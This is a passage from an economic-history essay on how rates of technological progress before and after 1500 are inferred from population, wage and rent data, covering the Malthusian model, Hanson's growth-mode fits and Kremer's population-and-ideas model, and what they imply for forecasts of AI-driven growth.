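# Rates of technological progress before and after 1500 and what they imply for AI-driven growth

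## How a rate of technological progress is inferred when there are no accounts

Governments measure economic growth with national accounts, yearly tallies of output and income that statistical offices began to compile in the twentieth century. No such accounts exist for most of the world before 1500, so economic historians infer how fast technology was improving from patchy evidence of population, labourers' wages and land rents. Their estimates inform an old debate over whether growth has been accelerating for millennia or jumped once or twice, and a newer one over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could multiply today's growth rate.

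In this literature, technology means the know-how that determines how much output given amounts of land, labour and capital yield. The term is broad enough to include a better crop rotation or a law that lets a tenant keep the gain from draining a field. Economists write the level of technology as A and call its growth rate the rate of technological progress.

### Three growth rates that come apart

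Suppose a better plough raises the harvest by 10% in a farming valley where everyone lives off the same fields. At first, total output, output per person and technology are all up by 10%. Better-fed families then raise more children, and some generations later the valley has a third more people. Total output is now up by a third as well, because the extra people also work. Output per person is back where it started, because each worker has less land. Technology is still up by 10%, because farmers still use the better plough. Someone who measured only output per person would therefore find no progress, and someone who measured only total output would overestimate it more than threefold.

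Rates of progress before 1500 were so low that doubling times convey them better than percentages. At a constant rate, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the rate in per cent. Growth of 0.05% a year doubles a quantity in about 1,400 years, and growth of 2% doubles it in about 35. Over a fifty-year working life, the slower rate adds 2.5%, which hardly anyone would notice, while the faster rate multiplies the quantity by 2.7.

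### The Malthusian model

The valley is a Malthusian economy, in which higher income raises population until income per person falls back towards its old level. Thomas Malthus set out the argument in 1798. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, point out that it requires only that people with higher incomes have more surviving children and that each additional worker on the same land adds less to the harvest than the one before.

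In the Malthusian model, an improvement in technology raises income only for a while. When income rises, couples marry earlier and have more children, and fewer people die of poverty. Malthus called these two limits on population the "preventive check" and the "positive check", and higher income loosens both. As the population grows, land per worker shrinks and income falls until births equal deaths. An epidemic also raises income temporarily, because the survivors have more land each, but their families grow and income falls again over the following generations.

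Something did keep families close to replacement size. World population rose from perhaps 100,000 in 130,000 BC to 770 million by 1800, but according to *The Logic of the Malthusian*, that growth implies an average of only 2.005 surviving children per woman.

The algebra is short. With N people and an amount of land T, output is

Y = A · N^(1−θ) · T^θ

where θ, the land share, is the percentage by which output rises when land rises by 1%. If landowners receive what their land adds to output, θ is also the share of all income that goes to them, which is why rent records are useful here. Dividing by N gives output per person:

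Y/N = A · (T/N)^θ

Suppose output per person stays constant and the amount of land does not change. Then A must rise by just enough to offset the crowding, and technology grows at θ times the growth rate of population. If income per person is rising too, its growth rate comes on top:

growth of A = growth of income per person + θ × growth of population

In the valley θ was one third, so a population increase of a third went with a 10% gain in technology.

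*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses the same world population figures as *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993). In those figures, world population grew by 0.6% a decade between 1200 and 1500. With θ at one third and income constant, this implies that technology grew by 0.2% a decade, a rate at which it would double in about 3,500 years.

Economists disagree on the value of θ. DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, multiplies average income by the square root of population to get an index of technology, which amounts to a θ of one half and would give 0.3% a decade. Bouscasse and colleagues use 0.70, based on how far English wages rose when the Black Death cut the population, and arrive at 0.4%. They warn that this wage response equals the land share only if labour can replace land as easily as the equation for Y implies. If substitution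 is harder, the same response is compatible with a land share of 0.46. The plausible values of θ therefore change the estimated rate by a factor of about two, which is much smaller than the gap between any of these rates and modern ones.

### What the inference takes for granted

The version of the formula with only population on the right-hand side is valid only if income was constant, which a Malthusian economy does not guarantee. *The determinants of income in a Malthusian equilibrium* (2023) shows that the level to which income returns depends on the death rate and on productivity in industry. Where more people die at any given income, population stops growing sooner and the survivors are better off. Industrial progress may also raise incomes rather than population, in which case an estimate based on population alone will miss it.

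Disease is the clearest case of how this can go wrong. England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, a period of frequent plagues. If income is held constant and θ is set at one third, the formula implies that a fifth of all technology was lost. But real wages rose substantially over the same years, as one would expect if the population fell while know-how survived. Including the wage rise in the calculation removes the apparent loss.

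Ignoring growth in usable land causes the opposite error. Farmers drained swamps and cleared forests, and much earlier, people settled uninhabited continents. If land grows as fast as population, people can multiply with no improvement in technique, so the term in the formula should be θ times the difference between population growth and land growth. Without this correction, the settlement of an empty continent would count as technological progress. The effect of climate is even harder to separate, because a run of good summers raises harvests just as a better plough does. Ashraf and Galor explicitly include climate and soil in their model's technology term.

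### Ashraf and Galor's test

If the model is right, countries with better technology in 1500 should have had more people per square kilometre but not higher incomes. Comparing countries directly would not be enough to test this, because larger populations may also produce more ideas and so better technology. To isolate differences in technology that the populations of 1500 could not have caused, Ashraf and Galor used the number of years since each country's inhabitants took up farming. They argued that an earlier start gave a society more time to develop writing, metalwork and transport. They then estimated the effect of those years on population density and, separately, on income, controlling for land quality, latitude, access to water and continent.

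Income estimates for 1500 exist for only 31 of the countries studied. Among these, 1% more years of farming went with 1.34% higher population density and 0.16% higher income, and the income effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across the 147 countries with density data, the effect on density was 1.09%. Some hidden trait could have made societies both early farmers and populous, so a further test predicted the start of farming from the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication in each region. In the 96 countries with such data, the estimated effect on density was 2.08%. An index of technology built from the archaeological record showed the same contrast between density and income for the years 1 and 1000.

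The contrast between the density and income effects is striking, but it is weaker evidence for constant income than it appears. The density effect has to be multiplied by θ before the two can be compared. With θ at one third, the density effect of 1.34 corresponds to a technology advantage of about 0.45, and an income effect of 0.16 is not small beside that. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that about a quarter of the early farmers' total advantage (0.16 out of 0.61) showed up as higher income. The margin of error around the income effect runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so the data can't rule out a share of zero or of a half.

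The population figures are a worse problem. They come from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978, and Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, regards its numbers before 1500 as little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones often estimated a place's density from what they thought its kind of economy could support, so some of the link between technology and density in the data may come from their assumptions. The atlas also gives one figure for a whole region in many cases, which Ashraf and Galor split among modern states by assuming equal density, so many of the "countries" are not independent observations. When Guinnane dropped these, the effect on density remained statistically significant but its size changed greatly. It seems fair to accept the direction of the result but put little weight on its size.

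### How strong the pull was

Another doubt is how quickly population responded to income. From English wages and population, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, so after a plague the population took more than a century to recover half its loss. Two earlier studies they cite put this recovery time at 107 and 431 years. With such a weak response, a few centuries of modest progress could keep wages well above their old level, and what historians call golden ages need no special explanation.

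In the valley example, a half-life of 107 years means that a century after the plough arrived, the population is up by about 15%, on its way to 33%, and income is still 5% above its old level. A historian who inferred progress from population alone, assuming constant income, would find only half of the progress that had occurred. With a half-life of 431 years, half of the population gain would still be to come after four centuries.

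This problem matters less for averages over long periods. If technology grows at a steady rate, income settles at the level that keeps population growing in step, so θ times population growth again equals the rate of technological progress. When that rate changes, income has to move to a new level, and population responds late. Rates inferred from population are therefore better evidence of how fast technology advanced over a millennium than of when it sped up, and much of the later argument is about that timing.

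Others doubt the mechanism itself, at least for England in its last pre-industrial centuries, but disagree about which part of it failed. *Was Malthus right?* finds that the positive check disappeared during the seventeenth century and the preventive check before 1740. Møller and Sharp (2008), in *Malthus in Cointegration Space*, find a strong preventive check, working through marriage, between 1560 and 1760, but could not find much effect of population on income, the other half of the model.

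### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

A series of rates can show whether growth is exponential or superexponential. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date. In its strict form, the percentage rate is proportional to the level, so a quantity twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate. Kremer derives this strict form for world population from the feedback loop between people and ideas.

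The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and initially grow by 1% a year, with continuous compounding. Each cell gives the year in which the quantity reaches the level on the left, with its growth rate at that point in brackets.

| Level | Exponential | Superexponential (rate rises by one percentage point per doubling) | Strictly hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (1%) | 0 (1%) | 0 (1%) |
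| 2 | 69 (1%) | 48 (2%) | 50 (2%) |
| 4 | 139 (1%) | 76 (3%) | 75 (4%) |
| 8 | 208 (1%) | 96 (4%) | 88 (8%) |
| 16 | 277 (1%) | 112 (5%) | 94 (16%) |
| 1,024 | 693 (1%) | 166 (11%) | 99.9 (1,024%) |

The hyperbolic quantity would become infinite in year 100. No real economy can do that, so the equation must stop applying by then. The quantity in the middle column never becomes infinite. Yet up to a level of 4 the two accelerating columns are almost identical, and nobody could tell them apart with data as rough as those for ancient populations.

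Economists summarise the pattern with the scale elasticity, B, the percentage by which the growth rate rises when the level rises by 1%. B is zero for exponential growth and one for strict hyperbolic growth. If B stays constant at any value above zero, the level reaches infinity at a finite date, which is later when B is smaller. With a B of one half and the same initial growth rate of 1%, that date would be year 200.

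Growth may have accelerated in jumps rather than along a smooth curve. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, notes that three constant growth rates fit the usual population estimates very well: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% from then until 300 years ago, and 0.7% since. Each period would be a growth mode, a long period of roughly constant growth that ends in a jump to a faster rate. He also finds that the evidence for hyperbolic growth depends heavily on the modern data.

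The older population estimates may not settle how growth changed over time, because their compilers had a particular growth curve in mind. Edward Deevey, whose estimates many later writers borrowed, assumed that both the area people occupied and their density within it had kept rising. Birchenall observes that this assumption produces ever-faster growth by construction. Guinnane reports that McEvedy and Jones preferred one figure for the year 1 because it fit an exponential curve better.

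Forecasts of AI-driven growth depend on which pattern history followed. If past growth was hyperbolic, the steady growth of recent generations looks like an interruption that began when people stopped having more children as they got richer, and that might end once machines can do research. If growth instead came in a few modes, each with a constant rate, forecasters have only two or three past jumps from which to guess whether another is coming and how large it would be.

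## World growth before and after 1500, and Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Most claims about whether world growth accelerated or jumped rely on the same few data series. McEvedy and Jones supplied the population figures, and the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated past output and income. The economist Bradford DeLong combined the two into a history of world output that starts a million years ago, and Robin Hanson, another economist, fitted growth modes to it.

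### Where the world series come from

McEvedy and Jones estimated population region by region and added up the results. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry 2023) reports that they based their estimates for before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today, and that they joked that they had, on rare occasions, "pulled figures out of the sky". Later compilers reused their numbers. Kremer took most of his figures between 10,000 BCE and 1920 from their atlas. HYDE, the database Newberry considers most accurate, differs from the atlas mainly in the twentieth century. HYDE's compilers put the uncertainty at about 25% for 1700 and 75% for the year 1. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (DeLong 1998) notes that nearly all long-run population series agree, but that this "does not mean that the estimates are correct".

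Maddison's figures are more reliable from 1820, the first year in his early estimates of average world income. He valued every country's output at a common set of 1990 prices, which makes incomes comparable across countries and centuries. For the time before 1820, Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy*, relied mostly on population data and looked for evidence of income in measures such as the share of people who lived in towns. Where he lacked evidence, he made assumptions. DeLong reports that Maddison preferred to hold income constant in Asia and Africa from 1500 to 1820 and to assume annual growth of 0.1% in Latin America and eastern Europe and 0.2% in western Europe. For most of Asia outside China, according to a passage that a reader quotes at Econlib, he thought it reasonable to assume incomes like China's and no great change over the first thousand years. People who cite his tables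 as evidence of stagnation often miss that he assumed the lack of growth there.

DeLong wanted a longer series in which income could vary. He compared the growth rate of world population with Maddison's world incomes from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War and found a nearly linear relationship, in which each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. He attributed this to the Malthusian mechanism and used it to estimate income from the growth rate of Kremer's population figures. The method gives an annual income of about $340 per person for a population that hardly grew, and $512 for 1500. Multiplying by population, he got a world product of $69 billion in the year 1, $218 billion in 1500 and about $2,050 billion in 1900, all in 1990 dollars.

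He also estimated that about three-quarters of world spending today goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. Ordinary price comparisons ignore the gain from having these goods, so he added a fourfold rise in output per person since 1800 to account for it, a factor he called somewhat arbitrary. In this version, which he preferred, world product in the year 1 is only $18.5 billion, and growth over the past two centuries is about 0.7 percentage points a year faster. Newberry prefers the unadjusted version, but Hanson used the adjusted one, which affects his results.

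DeLong's income estimates for years before 1820 provide no evidence about income because they are derived from population figures. For example, they fall by 28% between 1100 and 1300 because Kremer's population figure stays at 360 million from 1200 to 1300. Fitting a growth curve to DeLong's early estimates of world product therefore means fitting it to guesses about population, with swings in population growth counted twice.

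DeLong makes a better case that incomes were low in general. Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* compares European settlers in America, who had ample food and roughly doubled their numbers every generation, with world population, which grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345. DeLong reasons that something must have kept most people close to subsistence. Skeletons also suggest this, since men in farming societies stood about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 inches before farming and today. An ancient historian writing at Book and Sword in 2015 objected that a good deal of historical evidence contradicts DeLong's specific assumptions. Short skeletons and slow population growth make it likely that incomes were low, but they cannot show that incomes were constant, because a society could be a third richer in one century than in another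 and still be very poor in both.

### Growth by interval

The table uses Kremer's population figures as reproduced in Jones (1999), *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* The last two columns convert population growth into technological progress, using a land share of one third. The first of these assumes constant income, and the second uses the income growth in DeLong's unadjusted series.

| Interval | Population (millions) | Growth a year | Doubling time | Technology, income constant | Technology, income growth added |
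|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 4 to 170 | 0.04% | 1,850 years | 0.012% | 0.014% |
| 1 to 1500 | 170 to 425 | 0.06% | 1,130 years | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 330 years | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 136 years | 0.17% | 0.34% |
| 1850 to 1950 | 1,200 to 2,516 | 0.74% | 94 years | 0.25% | 1.25% |

Before 1500, the column with constant income is the better guide, because DeLong inferred income growth from the population figures. From 1500, the estimate has to include income growth, but nobody knows how much. DeLong's inferred incomes add 0.10 percentage points a year between 1500 and 1750, more than the population term. Maddison's assumptions would add less, because he allowed income growth of 0.2% a year only for western Europe and held incomes in Asia and Africa constant. The world average must therefore be well below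 0.2%, although DeLong's table for Maddison's version gives that rate for the whole world from 1500. Technology therefore advanced between 0.07% and 0.17% a year from 1500 to 1750, roughly four to eight times the rate before 1500. For 1850 to 1950, when the incomes come from Maddison's own estimates, income growth accounts for four-fifths of the total.

The small rise in the growth rate from the first row to the second depends on where one divides the series. Population grew from 4 to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, a rate of 0.004% a year. From 5000 BCE to the year 1 it grew by 0.07% a year, slightly faster than in the fifteen centuries that followed. The fastest long stretch of growth before 1500 was between 1000 and 200 BCE, when population tripled, a rate of 0.14% a year. Between 200 and 400 CE it did not grow. On these figures, growth sped up when farming spread and then fluctuated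 for several thousand years, though errors in the ancient data could easily hide a slow acceleration or produce a false one.

### Why 1500 is the usual dividing line

The population growth rate more than tripled after 1500, long before steam power. Ocean travel is one likely reason. DeLong's *Ensorcelled by þe Devil of Malthus* treats 3000 BCE to 1500 as one age, which ended when people could reliably cross the oceans. Ships then carried maize and potatoes from the Americas to the rest of the world, where these crops let land feed more people. Adopting them counts as technological progress, but it was a one-time gain, so part of the growth after 1500 may be a poor measure of how fast people were making new discoveries.

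The way the data are compiled also makes 1500 a likely choice for the break. Before 1600, Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* covers only the years 0, 1000 and 1500, so a researcher who uses it can hardly place a break anywhere else. DeLong's version of Maddison's income figures is flat until 1500 and rises afterwards because of how it was constructed.

The break is less sharp century by century than it is in the table. World population grew by 0.19% a year in both the eleventh and the fifteenth centuries, though the fifteenth-century growth was partly a recovery from plague. It grew by 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century, did not grow from 1600 to 1650, and grew by 0.33% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century. The average for 1 to 1500 is low because it includes long stretches with no growth, and such stretches became shorter after 1500.

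### Clark's and DeLong's rates of technological progress

In *A Farewell to Alms*, Clark (2007) puts the break at around 1800. He argues that income per person varied between societies before then but had no upward trend, so the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BC. Technology did improve, at a rate Clark puts well below 0.05% a year, or about a thirtieth of the modern rate. The estimates of 0.01% to 0.02% for the time before 1500 are well within that limit. The estimate of 0.07% for 1500 to 1750 is above it, although a land share of a quarter would lower the estimate to about 0.05%. Clark's single rate for all of history before 1800 shows how slow progress was, but because it is an average, it doesn't show the rise after 1500.

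DeLong calculates an index of useful ideas by multiplying average income by the square root of population, and sets it to 1 in 1870. The index gives a separate growth rate for each era.

| Period | Index at start and end | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 BCE to 150 CE | 0.147 to 0.29 | 0.060% |
| 150 to 800 | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.007% |
| 800 to 1500 | 0.31 to 0.46 | 0.056% |
| 1500 to 1770 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.17% |
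| 1770 to 1870 | 0.71 to 1.0 | 0.33% |
| Since 1870 | 1.0 to 27.1 | 2.1% |

By this measure, progress was no faster in the Middle Ages than in the Iron Age. Its rate tripled after 1500, doubled after 1770 and rose sixfold after 1870, which is why DeLong regards 1870 as the great break. DeLong's *Enlarging the Bounds of Human Empire* uses coarser periods and rounder numbers: 0.03% before 1500, 0.2% from 1500 to 1870 and 2% since. These figures show two jumps instead of three, about sevenfold after 1500 and tenfold after 1870.

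DeLong's figures for growth in the century before 1870 differ. The index levels in the table imply 0.34% a year, while *Slouching Towards Utopia*, his book on the economic history of the long twentieth century, gives 0.45% before 1870 and 2.1% afterwards. He calls the book's figures "perhaps my very crude personal guess". Strange Loop Canon's review of the book gives the matching doubling times: 2,000 years before 1500, 500 years from 1500 to 1770 and 150 years from 1770 to 1870. The acceleration at 1870 is sixfold if the earlier rate was 0.34% and a little under fivefold if it was 0.45%.

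The choice of a square root affects early rates much more than modern ones. The Overshoot's review of *Slouching Towards Utopia* reports that average income is nine times what it was in 1870 and population six times, so the index has risen by a factor of 9 × √6, or about 22. A land share of one third would lower that factor to about 16, but the annual rate over 150 years only from 2.1% to 1.9%. Before 1500, when nearly all growth was in population, the same change cuts the rate by a third. A smaller land share makes the contrast between modern and ancient progress look larger.

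Technology advanced by at most a few hundredths of a per cent a year before 1500, according to Clark, DeLong and the table of intervals. These three estimates are not independent, since all of them are inferred from guesses about population.

### Hanson's sum of exponentials

As far as he knew, Hanson was the first to formally fit a series of growth modes to world output, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He describes the data and fits in detail in a May 2000 draft. He used DeLong's adjusted series but replaced its earliest population figures, which dated from 1960, with estimates that draw on genetic evidence. These put the population at ten thousand two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. The resulting series had 54 data points.

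His simpler model treats world output W as several quantities added together, each with its own starting size c and doubling time D:

W(t) = c₁ · 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ · 2^(t/D₂) + …

The growth rate of the total is the average of the separate growth rates, weighted by each quantity's share of output. A fast-growing quantity therefore barely affects the total while it is tiny. Suppose 90% of the economy doubles every 900 years and 10% doubles every 15 years. The whole economy then grows by about 0.5% a year. After about 50 years the fast-growing part is larger than the rest, and after another 50 the whole economy is growing by a little over 4% a year.

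With only three terms, the fit was visibly poor because the actual industrial transition was slower than the one in the model. Hanson added a fourth term, with a doubling time of 58 years, and the average error fell to 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But he could find no natural interpretation for the 58-year term, which seemed only to stretch out the transition.

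He therefore tried another way of combining the terms. Economists call it a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is plain addition. A larger a makes the switch from the old mode to the new one more abrupt, as when farmers and hunters compete for the same land. An a close to zero makes the switch more gradual, as when better farming frees workers for industry and industry supplies better tools to farmers. Combining three terms in this way gave an average error of 1.7%. The estimated a was 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the move from farming to industry.

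| Growth mode | Doubling time, sum of exponentials | Became the largest term | Doubling time, CES | Became the largest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions give nearly the same estimates for hunting and farming, but they differ on industry. In the CES version, the industrial transition was only half complete in 2020, and the world economy, which was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, was heading toward doubling every 6.3 years.

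Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that adding the growth modes together, taken literally, means every later revolution was already present among our ape-like ancestors, growing at its own constant rate until it became large enough to notice. An industrial sector that doubles every 15 years and takes over in 1903 would have been 127 doublings smaller in the year 1, far less than one person's output. Hanson had a more sensible reading, in which a faster mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. He also suggested science as a part of the old economy that had grown at the new speed before anyone noticed. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

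### Extrapolating to the next mode

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that it would resemble earlier ones in how much faster it grows than its predecessor and in how much the economy grows before it arrives. In the CES version, farming doubled output about 240 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 150 times as fast as farming. He also compared hunting with animal evolution, in which the largest brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years, and found that hunting doubled about 160 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks.

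The date of the next mode is much less certain. Output doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. If industry lasts for as many doublings as an earlier mode, the date depends on how they are counted. By one count, industry had already passed both totals, and the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the doublings after industry becomes the largest term gives 2067 or 2075. Using the sixteen or so doublings of brain size instead gives 2072 or 2120, depending on the count. Hanson worked through a case in which the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041. Within six years, if nothing slowed it down, the economy would grow by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He mentioned computers replacing most human labour as one way this could happen.

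Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time shortened as he worked on the paper. When he announced *Long-Run Growth Trends* in June 1998, he put it between one month and four years. In the May 2000 draft he put it at weeks, and in the abstract of the December version he wrote that a new mode "might appear with a doubling time measured in days, not years".

The spread in forecasts comes mostly from the choice of model. In the sum of exponentials, past speed-ups include the two smaller steps around the unnamed 58-year term, and the next doubling time could be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. A four-year doubling time is growth of 19% a year, which would be extraordinary but far slower than doubling every fortnight. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, so there is little empirical basis for choosing between these forecasts.

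Hanson preferred the CES version, but it has predicted growth less accurately than the sum of exponentials. When he refitted both using only data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials implied that output would grow 35-fold by 2000 and the CES version 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold in DeLong's adjusted series and about 19-fold in the unadjusted one. The CES formula also implies a doubling about every 13 years between 2000 and 2019, but Roodman reports that world output doubled just once in those 19 years. Adding DeLong's allowance for new goods would shorten that to about 16 years, close to the 15 years implied by the sum of exponentials. There is also no sign of the acceleration that an unfinished transition requires. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* puts growth in income per person in the leading economies at about 2% a year since 1900, with recent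 data suggesting a slowdown if anything.

These checks concern a mode that was already under way. Forecasting a new one is harder, and the rule is based on few past transitions. Someone who applied it during the farming era, with only brain growth and hunting as precedents, would have expected the next mode to double output every four to six years. That is close to the fitted 6.3 years for industry, though the world economy has never grown that fast. If the farming era had lasted for 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, it would have continued until about the year 3200.

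### Eight parameters and two transitions

The sum of exponentials has four doubling times and four starting sizes, so Hanson could adjust eight numbers to fit 54 data points. The CES version also has eight, with three of each plus two values of a. With so many adjustable numbers, a close fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay Ben Garfinkel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2020, explained why. Even if one thinks three exponentials are as likely in advance as a simpler curve, that probability is spread over every possible combination of doubling times and dates. Any particular combination therefore starts out improbable, and the best one has to fit well enough to make up for that.

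The 54 points also contain less information than 54 independent points would. Hanson's estimate for hunting depends almost entirely on two of them, ten thousand people two million years ago and four million in 10,000 BCE, which by themselves imply a doubling time of 230,000 years. In the later data, he found that the main errors were swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring points tend to miss in the same direction and are not separate tests of the model. Roodman complains in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay that Hanson and most others in this literature never state what kind of errors their models allow, and argues that without this there is no rigorous way to call one fit better than another. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* interprets DeLong's series as a single curve whose growth rate rises as the economy gets larger.

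Garfinkel replied that the case for separate modes does not depend only on curve fitting. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital. Farmers could, but they depended on plants and muscle for energy, and organised research played almost no part in their growth. Such differences could plausibly have produced different growth rates. The commenter accepted this more readily for the change from foraging to farming than for the change from farming to industry. He objected that many separate changes would normally produce gradual acceleration unless something made them happen together. Garfinkel answered that the changes do seem to have happened within the same few centuries, even if historians cannot fully explain why. This seems a reasonable argument for treating farming as a distinct mode, but a weaker one for industry, whose transition Hanson could fit only by spreading it over centuries.

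It does not help predict the size of the next jump. Hanson based his estimate of that on two transitions in economic history and a comparison with brain size, which he admitted was not obviously about output. Two or three cases are too few to show how widely speed-up factors vary, so the forecast is less precise than the similarity of the three factors makes it look. Roodman adds that the logic has no natural stopping point. If a mode with a doubling time of days can follow industry, another that doubles in seconds could follow within days, and a theory built from steady growth rates would then go to infinity much as a hyperbola does.

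Growth within an era may not be exponential. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that capital and labour do not account for, rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. For the distant past, his model suggests that productivity grew linearly, with a slope that changed from one era to the next. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared the two patterns statistically and again favoured equal amounts. World output also depends on population and capital, so these results do not refute Hanson directly. But if productivity grows this way, its percentage growth rate falls as an era goes on, and there is no fixed doubling time to carry over from one mode to the next.

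## Kremer's model of population and ideas

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a single accelerating curve to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had no economic model to explain it. Kremer supplied one in 1993 by combining the Malthusian economy with the idea that more people make more discoveries.

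### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people are different. People can communicate, so they can act together against hunger and disease, and a large group may do this better than a small one. The authors therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

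growth of N = a · N^(1/k)

With k at 1, this is strict hyperbolic growth. The solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the date and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. The team collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and looked for the constants that fit them best. They got 179 billion for K, 0.99 for k and 2026.87 for t₀, give or take five and a half years. The typical error was 7%.

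Because k is so close to 1, the annual growth rate on this curve is roughly one divided by the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity. Growth is 1% a year with 100 years left, 2% with 50 and 10% with 10. Population doubles each time the remaining time halves.

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) made clear when the paper came out that von Foerster did not expect any of this to happen. November 13 was also his birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls from conversations with him that he wanted people to limit population growth before shortages limited it.

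The curve was fairly accurate for three decades. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960 and 5.0 billion for 1990, when the true figures were about 3.0 and 5.3 billion. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Birchenall revisited the forecast in an October 2026 essay for *Science* and, according to Nautilus, found that hyperbolic growth had predicted the population of the 1960s and 1970s better than conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low.

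Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) puts the peak of world population growth at 2.1% a year in 1968 and notes that the rate has since halved. The curve required growth to keep rising, and by the mid-1970s actual growth had fallen below the required rate. Population was still above the curve then, and dropped below it only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Anyone comparing the forecast with population totals alone would have noticed the failure almost twenty years late. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts world population in late 2026 at about 8.3 billion, a level the curve reaches in 2004.

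Von Foerster and his coauthors calculated in 1960 that the birth rate would have to fall by half to stop population growth. IBTimes UK reports that it has since fallen by slightly more than half, but the population is still growing, partly because people now live longer. Birchenall says the forecast failed because von Foerster took the demographic conditions of his own time to be permanent. He points out that someone who extrapolated Neolithic trends in 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

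### From more people to faster growth

Kremer's model has two parts. The first is about ideas. One farmer's use of a better plough design does not stop another from using it, so an invention costs the same whether ten people adopt it or ten million. Economists call such goods nonrival. Suppose that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. If each invention also raises technology by a given percentage, then

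growth of A = g · N

where g measures how inventive the average person is.

The second part is the Malthusian economy. With output per person back at its old level, ȳ, and the amount of land fixed and set to 1, the number of people that technology can support is

N = (A/ȳ)^(1/θ)

so population grows 1/θ times as fast as technology. Putting the two parts together gives

growth of N = (g/θ) · N

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is the doomsday equation with k equal to 1.

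Suppose θ is one third and a population of 100 million improves technology by 0.02% a year. Population then grows by 0.06% a year. At 200 million people, both rates double, to 0.04% and 0.12%. The first doubling of population takes about 830 years, the second about 420 and the third about 210, and the population becomes infinite after 1,667 years.

Ronald Lee had already combined a Malthusian population with improving technology in 1988. His equations also produce ever-faster growth but, as Roodman points out, they never reach infinity. Lee relied on Ester Boserup's argument that people adopt new methods when crowding forces them to. Kremer objected that incomes and the pace of invention rose together over most of history, whereas higher incomes should have made people less desperate for new methods. In his model, invention speeds up because a larger population has more potential inventors,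 even if none of them has more reason to invent.

The most populous countries have often not been the most inventive or the richest, and Kremer offers two explanations. The first is that technology spreads, even if slowly, so the relevant population is everyone whose inventions a country can use. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it could use technology from at least as many inventors and had the skills and institutions to do so. The second is that inventiveness may also depend on income. If people in crowded, poor countries have less time or schooling to invent things, a population increase caused by something like a change in the desired number of children could slow technological progress. With θ at one third, this would require each person's inventiveness to rise faster than the cube of income. The effect disappears over the long run because, in a Malthusian economy, population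 grows in response to better technology and income per person stays the same.

### When progress gets harder

The simple model assumes that a given number of people always improve technology by the same percentage, no matter how much they already know. Kremer relaxed this with an equation from unpublished work by Charles Jones:

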